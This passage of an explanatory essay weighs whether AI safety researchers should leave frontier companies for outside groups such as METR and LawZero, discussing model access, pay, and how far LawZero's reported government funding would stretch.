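Access is the companies' greatest advantage, especially for research that needs a model's weights or unreleased models. Embedded evaluators reduce that advantage, but a company that lets them in voluntarily can presumably also limit what they see. For policy work or research on public models, inside access matters much less, and outsiders are freer to publish. METR may suit someone like Benton particularly well, because he knows from experience what a company could leave out of a report.

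Pay makes leaving a frontier company harder than choosing an outside job in the first place, because few nonprofits or governments could match what someone at the company already earns.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, and he tells readers of his appeal that it and similar organisations need people like them. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts LawZero's funding from the Canadian and German governments at CAN$300 million, and Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. He therefore has an interest in persuading people to leave, though he has no shares that would rise in value if they did.

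The money is a lot for a safety nonprofit but very little compared with what a frontier company spends. Bengio puts it at more than $200 million, and $200 million would cover Anthropic's staff costs for about 11 days. If LawZero spent CAN$1 million a year on each researcher, including computing power, it could employ 60 people for five years. If all 1,300 people who signed the July letter joined on the same terms, the money would last about 12 weeks. Outside organisations can probably hire most of the people who leave now, but they would need far more money to employ everyone Bengio asks to consider leaving.

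LawZero is also trying to build advanced AI. Bengio says its systems will be safe by design, won't scheme and will follow human safety instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic also began with the aim of building AI more safely than others would. LawZero has no shareholders, which may help it avoid becoming like them, although OpenAI started as a nonprofit too. An engineer who moves there to stop speeding up AI should ask what research LawZero plans to publish, and whether a frontier company could use that research to build a stronger model.
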